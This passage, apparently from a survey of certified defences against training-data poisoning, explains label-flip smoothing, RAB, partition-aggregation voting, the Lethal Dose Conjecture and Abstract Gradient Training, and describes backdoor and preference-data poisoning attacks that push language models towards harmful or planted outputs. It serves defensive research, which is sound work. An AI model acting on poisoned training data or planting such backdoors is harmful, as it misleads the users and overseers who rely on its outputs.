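Rosenfeld and colleagues first attacked an ordinary classifier trained on Dogfish, a dataset with 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. They chose the labels to flip separately for each test image. With at most 23 flips, or 1.3% of the labels, they could change the prediction on more than 99% of the test images. Their smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips and just above 50% at 100 flips.

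The best noise level on Dogfish was only $q = 0.0001$. At that level, about 83% of the noisy label sets contain no flips, so an ensemble trained on sampled labels would consist mostly of identical models. The formula requires $1-p$ to be below about $10^{-184}$ to certify 23 flips, and Rosenfeld and colleagues needed high-precision arithmetic to compute such small numbers.

On MNIST 1/7 (ones and sevens, with 13,007 training images), the smoothed classifier was 94.5% accurate without an attack, compared with 99.1% for the undefended one. The table shows accuracy by number of label flips. The undefended row gives the accuracy that remained after a fairly simple attack, so a better attack might lower it, while the other rows give certified accuracy.

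| Classifier | 1 flip | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, under attack | 99.0% | 91.6% | 46.7% | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| Smoothed, $q = 0.3$ | 94.0% | 89.2% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| Smoothed, $q = 0.45$ | 78.6% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 65.6% | 59.5% |

More noise lowers the accuracy at small budgets and raises it at large ones. The figures for 2,000 flips are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that always answers "one" would get about 50% on this task at any budget. At 100 flips, the undefended classifier's accuracy under attack was still slightly higher than the smoothed classifier's guaranteed accuracy.

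Harder tasks gave smaller certificates. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 50,000 training images, certified accuracy fell to 50% at 175 flipped labels, or 0.35% of the total.

### Individual predictions and average accuracy

Earlier certified defences had mostly limited the average error over all test inputs. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) is a good example because it used three of the same datasets. The adversary sees the $n$ clean records and adds $\eta n$ new ones. The defender keeps only the records in a set $\mathcal{F}$ of plausible ones, for instance those close enough to the centre of their class, and trains a linear classifier on them by minimising a convex loss $\ell$.

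They limit the worst possible test loss by approximately

$$\min_\theta\Big[\frac1n\sum_{z \in D}\ell(\theta; z) + \eta\max_{z\in\mathcal{F}}\ell(\theta; z)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ denotes the classifier's parameters and $D$ the clean data. For a fixed classifier, the most damaging attack puts all the new records at the single worst point that the filter lets through. The defender's training minimises the total loss on clean and poisoned records together, so it does at least as well on that total as any fixed classifier would. An algorithm that alternates between finding the worst point and adjusting the classifier gives both the limit and a concrete attack to compare it with.

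The limit depends on the assumptions that the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data, and that discarding outliers changes little when the data are clean. Calculating it also requires the clean data, so it is a way to test a defence in advance, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues can compute their certificate from labels that may already be corrupt.

Steinhardt and colleagues certified that, with 30% added poison, an idealised defender who knows the true class centres has an error of at most 7% on MNIST 1/7 and 10% on Dogfish. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error on MNIST 1/7 to 40%. On IMDB film reviews, adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even against the idealised defender. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) later presented more powerful attacks on defences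 of this kind, which filter the training data.

An average guarantee doesn't protect any particular test input. An error of 7% on MNIST 1/7 means about 150 of the 2,163 test images are misclassified, and an adversary might be able to choose some of those images. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that such a guarantee is unacceptable for loan or parole decisions, because some people will be treated wrongly and nobody knows which. With a pointwise certificate, each applicant can learn how many training labels could be changed without altering their own decision.

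Pointwise certificates also imply an average guarantee. If 81.3% of the Dogfish test images are certified at 23 flips, no choice of 23 flips can reduce overall accuracy below 81.3%. The reverse doesn't hold, because an average guarantee doesn't identify which inputs are safe.

### Noise on the training inputs

As Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, pointed out, other kinds of noise can certify robustness to other kinds of poisoning. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, added Gaussian noise to the training inputs to defend against backdoors. They treat all the training inputs as one long vector, so the guarantee has the same form as the one for a single image. If the adversary changes the $i$-th input by $\delta_i$, a two-class prediction is safe as long as

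$$\sqrt{\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2^2} < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

If an adversary adds the same pattern to $r$ records, the certificate covers a pattern only $1/\sqrt{r}$ times as large as it would in one record. RAB works with neural networks, so it has to estimate $p$ by sampling. With 1,000 models in full agreement and $\sigma = 0.5$, the total certified change is about 1.23, which covers a pattern of size 0.39 in each of ten records or 0.12 in each of a hundred.

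Weber and colleagues tested patterns of size 0.1, which is equivalent to changing one pixel by a tenth of its range. For each experiment on MNIST (all ten digits) and CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned 1,000 networks on only 0.1% of the training images, or 50 to 60 pictures. They measured accuracy on test images for which the backdoor worked against an ordinary network. Certified accuracy on these images was 23–25% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 9–16% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. About 40% of the predictions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were correct under attack. On MNIST, a method that tries to detect poisoned records but offers no guarantee got 57–64%.

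RAB barely reduced ordinary accuracy on MNIST, from 92.7% to 92.6%. This was possible partly because Weber and colleagues also add noise to the test image, since a network trained only on noisy images does badly on clean ones. They fix this noise separately for each network, using a number computed from the network's own file, so the noise counts as part of the learner and doesn't weaken the certificate.

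The certificate covers only changes to the inputs. It guarantees that the prediction is the one the learner would have made without the patterns but with any false labels still in place. Weber and colleagues note that an adversary who only flips labels can still succeed.

### Smaller samples and less noise

RAB trains every model on all the poisoned records, so the noise has to be large enough to mask their combined effect. Later methods first draw a small random sample of the training set for each model. If 260 of 13,000 records are poisoned, a sample of 100 contains two of them on average. The required noise grows with the square root of the number of poisoned records a model is trained on, so sampling reduces it by a factor of about 11 in this example.

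*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines sampling with noise on inputs and labels, and gives a general way to compute the certificate for any such combination. In their test on MNIST 1/7, the adversary could change each poisoned image, and the test image, by up to 1. RAB's certificate was useless once more than 0.5% of the records were poisoned, while theirs kept a certified accuracy of over 45% with 2% poisoned.

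Noise on the inputs helps only against small changes. Rose and Oprea found that on MNIST it certified robustness to many more poisoned records than sampling alone when each record could move by at most 1, but this advantage almost disappeared when each could move by 2. Noise on the labels improved on sampling alone only in two-class tasks. An image stays recognisable when each of its many pixels is slightly wrong, but it has only one label, and a model learns nothing useful from a record whose label is wrong.

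Training still takes a lot of computation, with 10,000 models needed for MNIST in these experiments. Like Rosenfeld and colleagues, some researchers have avoided this by finding certificates for particular learners, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines. Others dropped the noise, split the training set into separate parts and trained one model on each. Their certificates soon surpassed those of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

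## Partitioned training with a majority vote

Smoothing uses random noise to hide the effect of any single record. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020; published at ICLR 2021) instead lets each record influence only one of many models. Levine and Feizi describe the certificate for this method, usually called DPA, as the first to cover general poisoning, in which an adversary may insert and delete records of any kind.

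### One record, one vote

DPA can be built on any deterministic learner and has three steps:

1. A hash function turns each training record into a whole number. The remainder after dividing that number by $k$ decides which of $k$ parts the record goes to.
2. The learner trains one model on each part.
3. Every model votes on the test input, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the smaller number wins.

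For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the hash. With $k = 50$, an image whose pixel values add up to 10,437 goes to part 37.

Inserting or deleting a record changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. After $b$ such changes, the winning class $c$ has lost at most $b$ votes and any other class $c'$ has gained at most $b$. If $n_c$ and $n_{c'}$ are the original vote counts, $c$ still wins as long as

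$$n_c - b \ge n_{c'} + b + \mathbb{1}[c' < c].$$

The last term is 1 if $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Solving for $b$ gives the certificate, which is half the vote margin, rounded down:

$$b \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

Suppose 34 of 50 models vote for class 3, 12 for class 1 and 4 for other classes. Class 1 would win a tie, so the certificate covers $\lfloor (34 - 12 - 1)/2 \rfloor = 10$ insertions or deletions. After the ten most damaging changes, class 3 still leads by 24 votes to 22. An eleventh could tie the vote at 23 each, and class 1 would win.

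Replacing a record deletes it from one part and may insert the substitute into another, so each replacement counts twice and the certificate covers only five replacements. Changing a label affects only one part, because the pixel sum that determines a record's part does not depend on its label. The same margin therefore covers ten relabelled records.

The proof requires only that the learner always produce the same model from the same part. Levine and Feizi could therefore use neural networks by sorting the records within each part and fixing the random seeds. The certificate also has no sampling error, but it is pessimistic because it assumes that a single bad record can give the adversary full control of a model's vote.

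### Why the hash ignores the other records

The hash must depend only on the record itself, and not on its position, the size of the dataset or the other records. If the records were instead sorted and assigned to the parts in turn, the parts would be equal in size, but a new record at the front of the list would push every later record into the next part, and all 50 models could change.

An adversary who knows the hash function can choose pixel values that send each bad image to a different part. This doesn't weaken the certificate, which already assumes that every change affects a different model.

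Information can also leak between parts during training. Levine and Feizi noticed that the training code they had adopted rescaled images using constants calculated from the whole training set. A single record could therefore have affected every model, so they calculated the constants separately for each part.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to graphs, whose nodes may depend on each other. The proof still works because each edge or label belongs to exactly one part, and changing it can't move anything else to a different part.

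### Hiding records instead of pixels

Levine and Feizi adapted DPA from *randomised ablation*, their earlier defence against altered test inputs. That method makes many copies of an image, keeps a small random selection of pixels in each and blanks out the rest. A classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. An adversary who changes a few pixels can influence only the copies that keep at least one of those pixels.

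An older method replaced pixels with random values, much as Rosenfeld and colleagues flip labels at random. With ablation, the classifier can distinguish the genuine pixels, so it makes better use of them. On ImageNet, the certificate for the median image covers 16 changed pixels with ablation, up from 1 with the older method.

In DPA, the training set takes the place of the image and records take the place of pixels. A direct translation would draw a separate random sample of records for each model. If each sample contains $s$ of $m$ records and the adversary changes $r$ of them, the chance that a sample contains a changed record is

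$$1 - \binom{m-r}{s}\Big/\binom{m}{s}.$$

With 60,000 records and 200 changed labels, a random sample of 50 records has a 15.4% chance of containing at least one changed label. If the records are instead split into non-overlapping parts of 50, there are 1,200 models, and the changed labels affect at most 200 of them, or 16.7%. The adversary therefore gains very little from the split. The advantage of splitting is that 1,200 models are enough for an exact certificate, whereas random samples would require many more models just to estimate the vote shares.

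### The cost of small parts

The certificate cannot exceed half the number of models, so a large certificate requires many parts. But with more parts, each model trains on fewer records. The table shows this trade-off in Levine and Feizi's original experiments, which included a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions certified for half the test images |
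|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On MNIST, voting recovers most of the accuracy lost by training on small parts. A model trained on only 20 digits is wrong half the time, but 3,000 such models make different mistakes, and their majority vote is right 93% of the time. CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn from small samples. Even with only 50 parts, the vote is wrong on three images in ten, and the certificate for the median image covers 4 replacements in a training set of 50,000.

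Small parts reduce accuracy much less if the models can also learn from data that the adversary can't change. If the adversary can change only labels, every model can use all the images without their labels. Sorting the images and assigning them to the parts in turn is also safe, because changing labels doesn't change the order. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this version of DPA was 89.0% accurate and certified half the test images against 392 label flips, compared with 175 for the earlier method of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

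Levine and Feizi trained models to tell ones from sevens, giving each model a single label. They first sorted the images into two clusters without using any labels, so each model needed its label only to determine which cluster was which digit. Certified accuracy was 95.5% at 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels. It was this high mostly because ones and sevens are easy to separate without labels.

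Newer methods also rely on trusted data or calculate the robustness of each model. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) starts from a large pre-trained model and certifies how it learns a new task from a few labelled examples. On one set of small images, its method had a certified accuracy of 96% when three of the labelled examples could be poisoned. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the assumption that one flipped label can control a model. It calculates how many flipped labels each model can withstand, and finds that under this analysis an ensemble with few parts can beat one with very many.

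A large dataset does not always allow many parts. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested DPA on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They estimate that accuracy suffers once the number of parts exceeds roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of records the task requires. The largest ensemble in their timing tests had 16 models, so its certificate could cover at most 8 changes.

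Training these 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one ordinary network, because Wang and Feizi made each model narrower. Classifying 50,000 images took longer, 78 seconds instead of 14.

### Using each record more than once

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) strengthened the certificate without giving each model less data. Finite Aggregation hashes the records into $kd$ small parts and trains $kd$ models. A fixed rule sends each part to $d$ models, so every model trains on $d$ parts, which is still about $1/k$ of the data. Each record still reaches $1/k$ of the models. With $d = 1$, the method is the same as DPA.

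The certificate improves because it can account for how the models that share a record already vote. Suppose $d = 32$, and that among the 32 models trained on one small part, 22 vote for class 3, 8 for class 1 and 2 for other classes. A bad record in this part may control all 32 votes, but 8 of them already go to class 1. Switching the other 24 to class 1 reduces the lead of class 3 over class 1 by $2 \cdot 22 + 2 = 46$ votes. A certificate that ignored how these models vote would have to allow for a loss of 64.

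In general, a bad record reduces the lead, as a share of all votes, by at most

$$\frac{1}{k}\big(1 + v_c - v_{c'}\big),$$

where $v_c$ and $v_{c'}$ are the vote shares of the two classes among the $d$ models that use the record. For a budget of $b$, the certificate adds up the $b$ largest of these losses, since the adversary will choose the parts where the damage is greatest. This keeps the improvement modest. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, 38% of the test images got a larger certificate, by an average of 1.18 records. This required 1,600 models instead of 50.

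In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) changed the vote instead. After the first round, each model votes for one of the two leading classes, so models that first voted for a different class can still affect which of the two wins. They also tested a boosted version of DPA that trains $d$ models on each part. The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ for different numbers of insertions or deletions.

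| Method | 5 changes | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation, $d = 32$ | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| DPA with a run-off | 59.8% | 49.1% | 36.0% | 21.3% |
| Boosted DPA, $d = 16$ | 61.0% | 50.9% | 39.3% | 26.0% |
| Boosted DPA, $d = 32$ | 65.8% | 60.9% | 55.5% | 47.0% |

The certified accuracy in the last row looks suspiciously high. Doubling $d$ from 16 to 32 raises certified accuracy at 20 changes from 26% to 47%, whereas doubling it in the other experiments changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The row above is a safer guide to these methods' performance. On MNIST with 1,200 parts, boosted DPA with $d = 16$ certified 67.3% of the test images at 400 changes, compared with 61.8% for ordinary DPA.

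### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

These refinements add a few percentage points. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit on how much poison any learner can tolerate, which would apply even to completely different methods.

For a single test input, let $n$ be the smallest number of clean records from which some learner can classify it correctly with a given probability. According to the conjecture, for any learner trained on $N$ records, an adversary can reduce the chance of a correct answer to that of a random guess with an average of at most a constant times $N/n$ insertions and deletions. If a task needs 1,000 records and the training set has 50,000, $N/n$ is 50. The conjecture does not cover learners that ignore their data.

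Intuitively, if $N/n$ of $N$ records are bad, a random sample of $n$ contains one bad record on average. Unlike the square-root limit from concentration of measure, this limit depends on how much data the task requires, not on how often the learner fails by chance.

DPA would then be optimal up to a constant. Suppose it uses the most data-efficient learner and splits the data into $k = N/n$ parts of $n$ records each. If the winning class leads by a share $\Delta$ of the votes, the certificate covers about

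$$\frac{\Delta k}{2} = \frac{\Delta}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{n}$$

changes. Both this number and the conjectured limit are proportional to $N/n$, so a different method could improve only the constant. In the example with 34 votes against 12, $\Delta$ is 0.44 and the formula gives 11, or 10 with the tie rule.

A practical way to make DPA more robust is to use learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues added stronger data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, their models became as accurate as before with half the data, so they could double the number of parts. DPA then tolerated about twice as many changes with similar accuracy, and more than three times as many on the traffic signs. They also found that DPA was about as robust as a nearest-neighbour defence that had seemed much stronger, once both used the same image features.

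Wang and colleagues present proofs for three simplified tasks. In the easiest, each of $k$ classes has exactly one possible input, and the learner only has to match labels to inputs. This takes on the order of $k$ clean records, and poisoning about $1/k$ of the data defeats any learner. In the hardest, $m$ unrelated inputs have arbitrary labels, so the learner must have seen the test input before. This takes on the order of $m$ records, and the adversary only has to alter the copies of that input, which make up about $1/m$ of the data.

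In the third task, each class forms a round, normally distributed cloud. The proof uses a second, similar set of clouds for which a different answer would be correct. If the two data distributions differ by a share $\delta$, an adversary can make one look like the other by changing $\delta N$ records on average. A learner also needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ clean records to tell the two distributions apart.

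But telling similar clouds apart can take many more records than that minimum. Suppose there are two classes on a line, both with a variance of 1, and the test input is closer to one centre by only 0.01. Since sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, finding the closer centre takes on the order of 10,000 clean records. With a million training records, $N/n$ is therefore about 100. But a learner that compares the medians of the two classes should withstand about 2,000 replacements, because it takes that many to move a median by 0.01.

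As the difference between the distances shrinks, the ratio between these two numbers grows without limit, so the conjecture seems to fail if the constant must be the same for every task. Partitioning is also far from optimal in this example, since parts of 10,000 records would give only 100 models and a certificate of at most 50. None of the proofs covers tasks like CIFAR-10, where the evidence for the conjecture consists of the experiments with better learners.

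### One budget for many test inputs

All the certificates so far are pointwise, meaning that each covers a single test input. If an attacker must use the same altered training set against many test inputs, the changes that flip one prediction may not help flip another.

Suppose five models vote on three test inputs, each with two possible classes. Models 1, 2 and 3 are right about input A, models 3, 4 and 5 about input B, and models 1, 2 and 4 about input C. Each prediction can be flipped by controlling one of the models that got it right, so none has a pointwise certificate for one change. But no model is right about all three inputs, so a single change can flip at most two of the three predictions.

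A *collective certificate* finds this guaranteed number. Chen and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation problem in 2022. If the adversary controls a set $A$ of at most $b$ models, the largest number of predictions that can flip is

$$\max_{|A| \le b}\ \sum_i \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_{j \in A} g_{ij} \ge \tau_i\Big].$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the lead that the adversary has to overcome on input $i$, and $g_{ij}$ is the most that changing model $j$'s vote can reduce that lead. The value of $g_{ij}$ is 2 if the model votes for the winner, 0 if it votes for the rival, and 1 otherwise. The remaining predictions are safe, although nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

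Wang and colleagues compared both kinds of certificate on CIFAR-10 in their work on Finite Aggregation, using a budget of one change. With DPA and 50 parts, certified accuracy was 67.9% when the adversary could choose a different change for each image and 68.8% when it had to use the same change for all of them. The exact calculation requires a lot of computation for larger budgets.

### Certificates for generated text

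Ghitu and Wicker applied partitioning to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (February 2026). They split the fine-tuning data, trained a copy of the same pre-trained model on each part, and had the copies vote on each token. The budget again counts insertions and deletions.

They distinguish two guarantees. A token is *stable* if no attack within the budget can change it, which is the ordinary DPA certificate with tokens in place of classes. An output is *valid* if no attack within the budget can produce a specific harmful text. Validity often matters more, since an answer can be phrased in many harmless ways.

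Suppose 20 models cast 9 votes for "I", 7 for "Sorry" and 4 for "Sure", and ties go to the token listed first. Two changes could make "Sorry" win by 9 votes to 7, so the first token is stable for only one change. If the harmful answer begins with "Sure", the adversary has to overtake both other tokens, and the best strategy is to keep taking votes from whichever is ahead. After three changes, "I" and "Sure" have 7 votes each and "I" wins the tie, so "Sure" needs a fourth change to win. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates this minimum number of changes.

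Longer outputs are harder to certify because each token depends on the ones before it. One solution is to hold a vote after every token and have all the models continue from the winner. If no attack within the budget can change the first token, the second vote starts from the same text as it would without an attack, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. The certificate for the whole text is the smallest certificate among its tokens. To certify validity, Ghitu and Wicker feed the models the beginning of the harmful text and check whether an attack could force the next token.

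The models can also vote on whole phrases. They then wait for each other less often, but may split their votes between slightly different wordings.

Ghitu and Wicker trained models to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on each. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For half of the test requests, an attack would need to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the total, to produce a different valid tool call. This is almost the maximum for 500 models. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3.

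These large certificates depend on trusting the pre-trained model. All 500 copies start from it, so poison in its original training data could affect every vote.

The second experiment used human preference data for training models to give helpful and harmless answers. It divided the data into 20 parts and used three models with one to four billion parameters. The table gives the range across the three models. Each harmful text is the less safe of a pair of answers in the dataset.

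| Guarantee | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token stays the same, DPA | 86–95% | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| First token stays the same, DPA with a run-off | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| First token isn't the harmful one | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Average length of the unchanged opening, DPA with a run-off | 8 tokens | 3–5 tokens | about 1 token |
| Average length over which the harmful text is ruled out | 20–25 tokens | 18–22 tokens | 8–9 tokens |

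Even after a single change to the training data, only about the first eight tokens of the answer are certain to stay the same. Ruling out a particular harmful answer is easier, but it doesn't rule out a differently worded answer that is just as harmful.

Ghitu and Wicker also calculated collective certificates for groups of 100 prompts. They argue that an attack on a conversation has to keep working over several replies, so its budget must cover all of them. With 9 changes, the share of prompts whose first token can't become the harmful one rose from 26–55% to 93–99%.

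Sharing the same budget made almost no difference to stability, and the improvement above needs checking. The paper's formula finds the largest share of prompts that an attack can change, but the theorem below it uses that number as the share that stay safe. A condition in the formula also excludes the models that an adversary could exploit and allows the ones that already vote for the harmful token. These may only be misprints, but if the software contains them too, the collective figures are wrong.

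Partitioning also helped against a practical attack that altered about 10% of the preference data to make the models mention a chosen company, person or topic. In the worst case for an ordinary model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the ensemble. No certificate for an ensemble of 20 models covers nearly that much poisoned data. Part of the improvement may come from shorter training, since each model in the ensemble trained for 250 steps and the ordinary model trained for 5,000.

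## Certified training when a few records move a bounded distance

Partitioned training protects against an adversary who can put anything into the training set. Some real adversaries can make only slight changes, such as hiding a faint pattern in a few training photographs. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes such an adversary by limiting how many records are altered and how far each one moves. It then bounds the effect on a single model that trains in the usual way, without voting or added noise.

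### Two budgets

The adversary picks at most $b$ records and replaces each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ with a pair $(x_i', y_i')$ such that

$$\lVert x_i' - x_i \rVert_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert y_i' - y_i \rVert_q \le \nu.$$

All other records stay the same. $p$ and $q$ specify the norms. If $\nu = 0$, the adversary can alter only inputs, and if $\varepsilon = 0$, only labels. The 2024 version also allows separate counts for inputs and labels, so the adversary can alter the inputs of some records and the labels of others.

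The norm ball now surrounds a training record instead of the test input, so each substitute stays close to the record it replaces. If $\varepsilon$ and $\nu$ are large enough to cover every possible record, the definition allows unrestricted substitution. The next section covers the case where $b$ equals the size of the training set, so every record can move slightly.

Which learner is more robust can depend on both budgets. In the first section's example of six records on a line with fixed labels, moving $b$ records by $\varepsilon$ each shifts the mean learner's threshold by at most $b\varepsilon/6$, so flipping the prediction at 2 requires $b\varepsilon \ge 12$. One record would have to move by at least 12, or two records by at least 6 each. The median learner withstands any change to a single record, but its prediction flips if the records 2 and 3 each move up by 4. The mean learner is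 therefore more robust against an adversary who can move two records by up to 5 each, even though it tolerates fewer unrestricted replacements.

### Why training is harder to verify than a fixed network

A certification method is *sound* if everything it certifies is true, and *complete* if it certifies everything that is true. A method that never certifies anything is sound but useless. The vote-margin certificate for partitioned training is sound but incomplete, because a prediction may withstand more changes than the margin guarantees. When an incomplete method fails to certify a prediction, a successful attack may or may not exist.

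Researchers have sound and complete methods for checking small trained networks against altered inputs. The weights are known numbers, and only the input varies. Many networks consist of linear layers and *ReLU* units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A verifier can describe such a network with linear constraints and one yes-or-no decision per ReLU unit.

During training the weights vary too, because they depend on the altered records. Each layer then multiplies one unknown by another, which makes the constraints quadratic. The verifier also has to track how the gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the weights) are calculated for every record in every batch. A network with 100 ReLU units involves 100 yes-or-no decisions for one test input, but 500,000 when it is trained for 50 steps on batches of 100 records.

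### Abstract Gradient Training

Sosnin and colleagues avoid most of this work by giving up completeness. Their method, *Abstract Gradient Training* (AGT), runs alongside ordinary training and keeps a range for each parameter. Together, the ranges form a box that contains every parameter vector the adversary could have produced so far. The box starts as a single point, the initial weights, and each training step updates it as follows:

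1. For each record in the batch, AGT calculates a range for the gradient, allowing for any parameters in the box and any permitted change to the record.
2. It combines these into a range for the average gradient, assuming that at most $b$ records in the batch have changed.
3. It multiplies this range by the learning rate and subtracts it from the box.

After the last training step, AGT calculates the range of scores each class could receive for a test input, over all parameters in the final box. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest of every other class, no permitted attack can change the prediction. This check is sound because the box contains every parameter setting a permitted attack can reach, but it is incomplete because the box also contains settings that no such attack can reach.

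Suppose each batch has 1,000 records, the adversary can replace 10 of them with anything, and the learning rate is 0.1. A single record could have an enormous gradient, so training has to *clip* every entry of each record's gradient to between −1 and 1. Replacing one record then changes the sum of the gradients by at most 2 for any parameter. Ten replacements change the sum by at most 20 and the average by at most 0.02, so after the first step no parameter is more than 0.002 from its clean value.

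If the records can move only a short distance, the range is often much narrower. If moving a record by $\varepsilon$ changes each entry of its gradient by at most 0.05, ten altered records shift a parameter by at most 0.00005. Clipping is then optional, because confining each record to a small ball already limits its gradient.

### Why the bounds loosen

In the second step, the parameters are already uncertain, so the gradients of the 990 unchanged records are uncertain too. The ranges therefore grow even if the adversary makes no further changes.

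AGT's ranges can also grow when the real differences would shrink. Suppose the average clean gradient for a parameter $\theta$ is $\theta$ itself, so that training pulls the parameter towards 0. If a poisoned run is a distance $r$ from the clean run, the next step reduces that distance to $0.9r$, and new replacements add at most 0.002, so the distance never exceeds 0.02. But AGT treats the parameter and its gradient as if they varied independently, and combines the highest parameter value with the lowest gradient. The range therefore grows to $1.1r + 0.002$ on each side. After 40 steps it extends 0.89 in each direction, over 40 times the true limit.

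A box also can't represent relationships between parameters. Altering one record might raise the first parameter the most, while altering a different record might raise the second the most. An adversary who can alter only one record has to choose between them, but the box still includes the corner where both parameters are at their highest.

Sosnin and colleagues measured this loss of precision in *Abstract Gradient Training*, their framework paper of November 2025. They trained a model with ten parameters on 128 points in 14 steps and let the adversary flip one label. The table shows the total width of the ranges for the final parameters, where smaller is better.

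| Calculation | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, one step at a time | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear approximation, all 14 steps together | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact constraints, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact constraints, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Trying all 128 flips confirmed that the ranges in the last row are as narrow as possible. Exact constraints help much less when the calculation reduces the result to a box after every step. Most of the looseness in this example therefore comes from discarding the dependencies between parameters after each step.

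AGT gives better guarantees with large batches, few passes over the data and small networks. Large batches help because a fixed number of altered records makes up a smaller share of each average. AGT also gives the adversary the full budget in every batch, because it doesn't track which records have already changed. Across the whole training set, the certificate covers changes to at most $b$ records, since all of them might land in the same batch.

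### Results on larger problems

AGT usually adds less time than the training itself takes. Sosnin and colleagues tested AGT and partitioned training under label flips on MNIST, with each image reduced to 32 features. AGT computed its guarantees in a few seconds, while the partitioned ensemble, with its 3,000 models, took about 20 hours. The ensemble's guarantees were stronger at every budget they tested. AGT beat label smoothing only when the number of flips was small.

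The larger experiments trained only the final layers of a network. In one, Sosnin and colleagues started from a network that could tell normal retinal scans from two kinds of abnormal ones, and fine-tuned its last layer to recognise a third kind. Each batch of 6,000 scans contained 3,000 of the new kind, any of which the adversary might have altered. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's until about 600 labels per batch, or 20% of those on the new scans, could be wrong. When the adversary could instead change pixels, the guaranteed improvement disappeared once about 500 scans could be altered by slightly more than 0.02.

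As with the other certificates that build on a pre-trained network, these guarantees assume that the earlier layers are clean.

### Deleted records and private predictions

The same procedure works for deletions, with a different second step. For any one parameter, the average gradient is highest after removing the $b$ records with the smallest gradients and lowest after removing the $b$ with the largest. Clipping is unnecessary because the adversary adds nothing. Sosnin and colleagues compared four kinds of change in a test on 3,000 points, and deletion gave the tightest guarantees.

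They suggest using this for *machine unlearning*, the task of removing a person's data from a trained model. If removing any $b$ records and retraining would leave a prediction unchanged, the model can keep giving that prediction until more than $b$ people have asked for deletion. This avoids retraining after every request, but it isn't unlearning in the usual sense, because the parameters still depend on the deleted records. Someone with access to the parameters might be able to extract information that the predicted class doesn't reveal.

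Certificates for replacements can also reduce the noise needed for private predictions. The simplest private method scales its noise to the largest change that replacing one record could ever cause. For a yes-or-no answer, coded as 1 or 0, the method must always allow for a change of 1, even though many answers are far more stable.

Sosnin and colleagues therefore use *smooth sensitivity*, which Nissim and colleagues introduced in 2007. For every dataset that differs from the real one in $k$ records, they take the largest change in the answer that another replacement could cause and multiply it by $e^{-\beta k}$, where $\beta$ depends on the desired privacy. The largest product determines the noise. If AGT certifies an answer for $K$ replacements, the product is zero for every $k$ below $K$, so the smooth sensitivity is at most $e^{-\beta K}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $K = 23$, this bound is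 0.10 instead of 1. The poisoning certificate thus helps make a learner's answers private, which is the reverse of using group privacy to derive a certificate from a private learner.

### Exact, statistical and label-only alternatives

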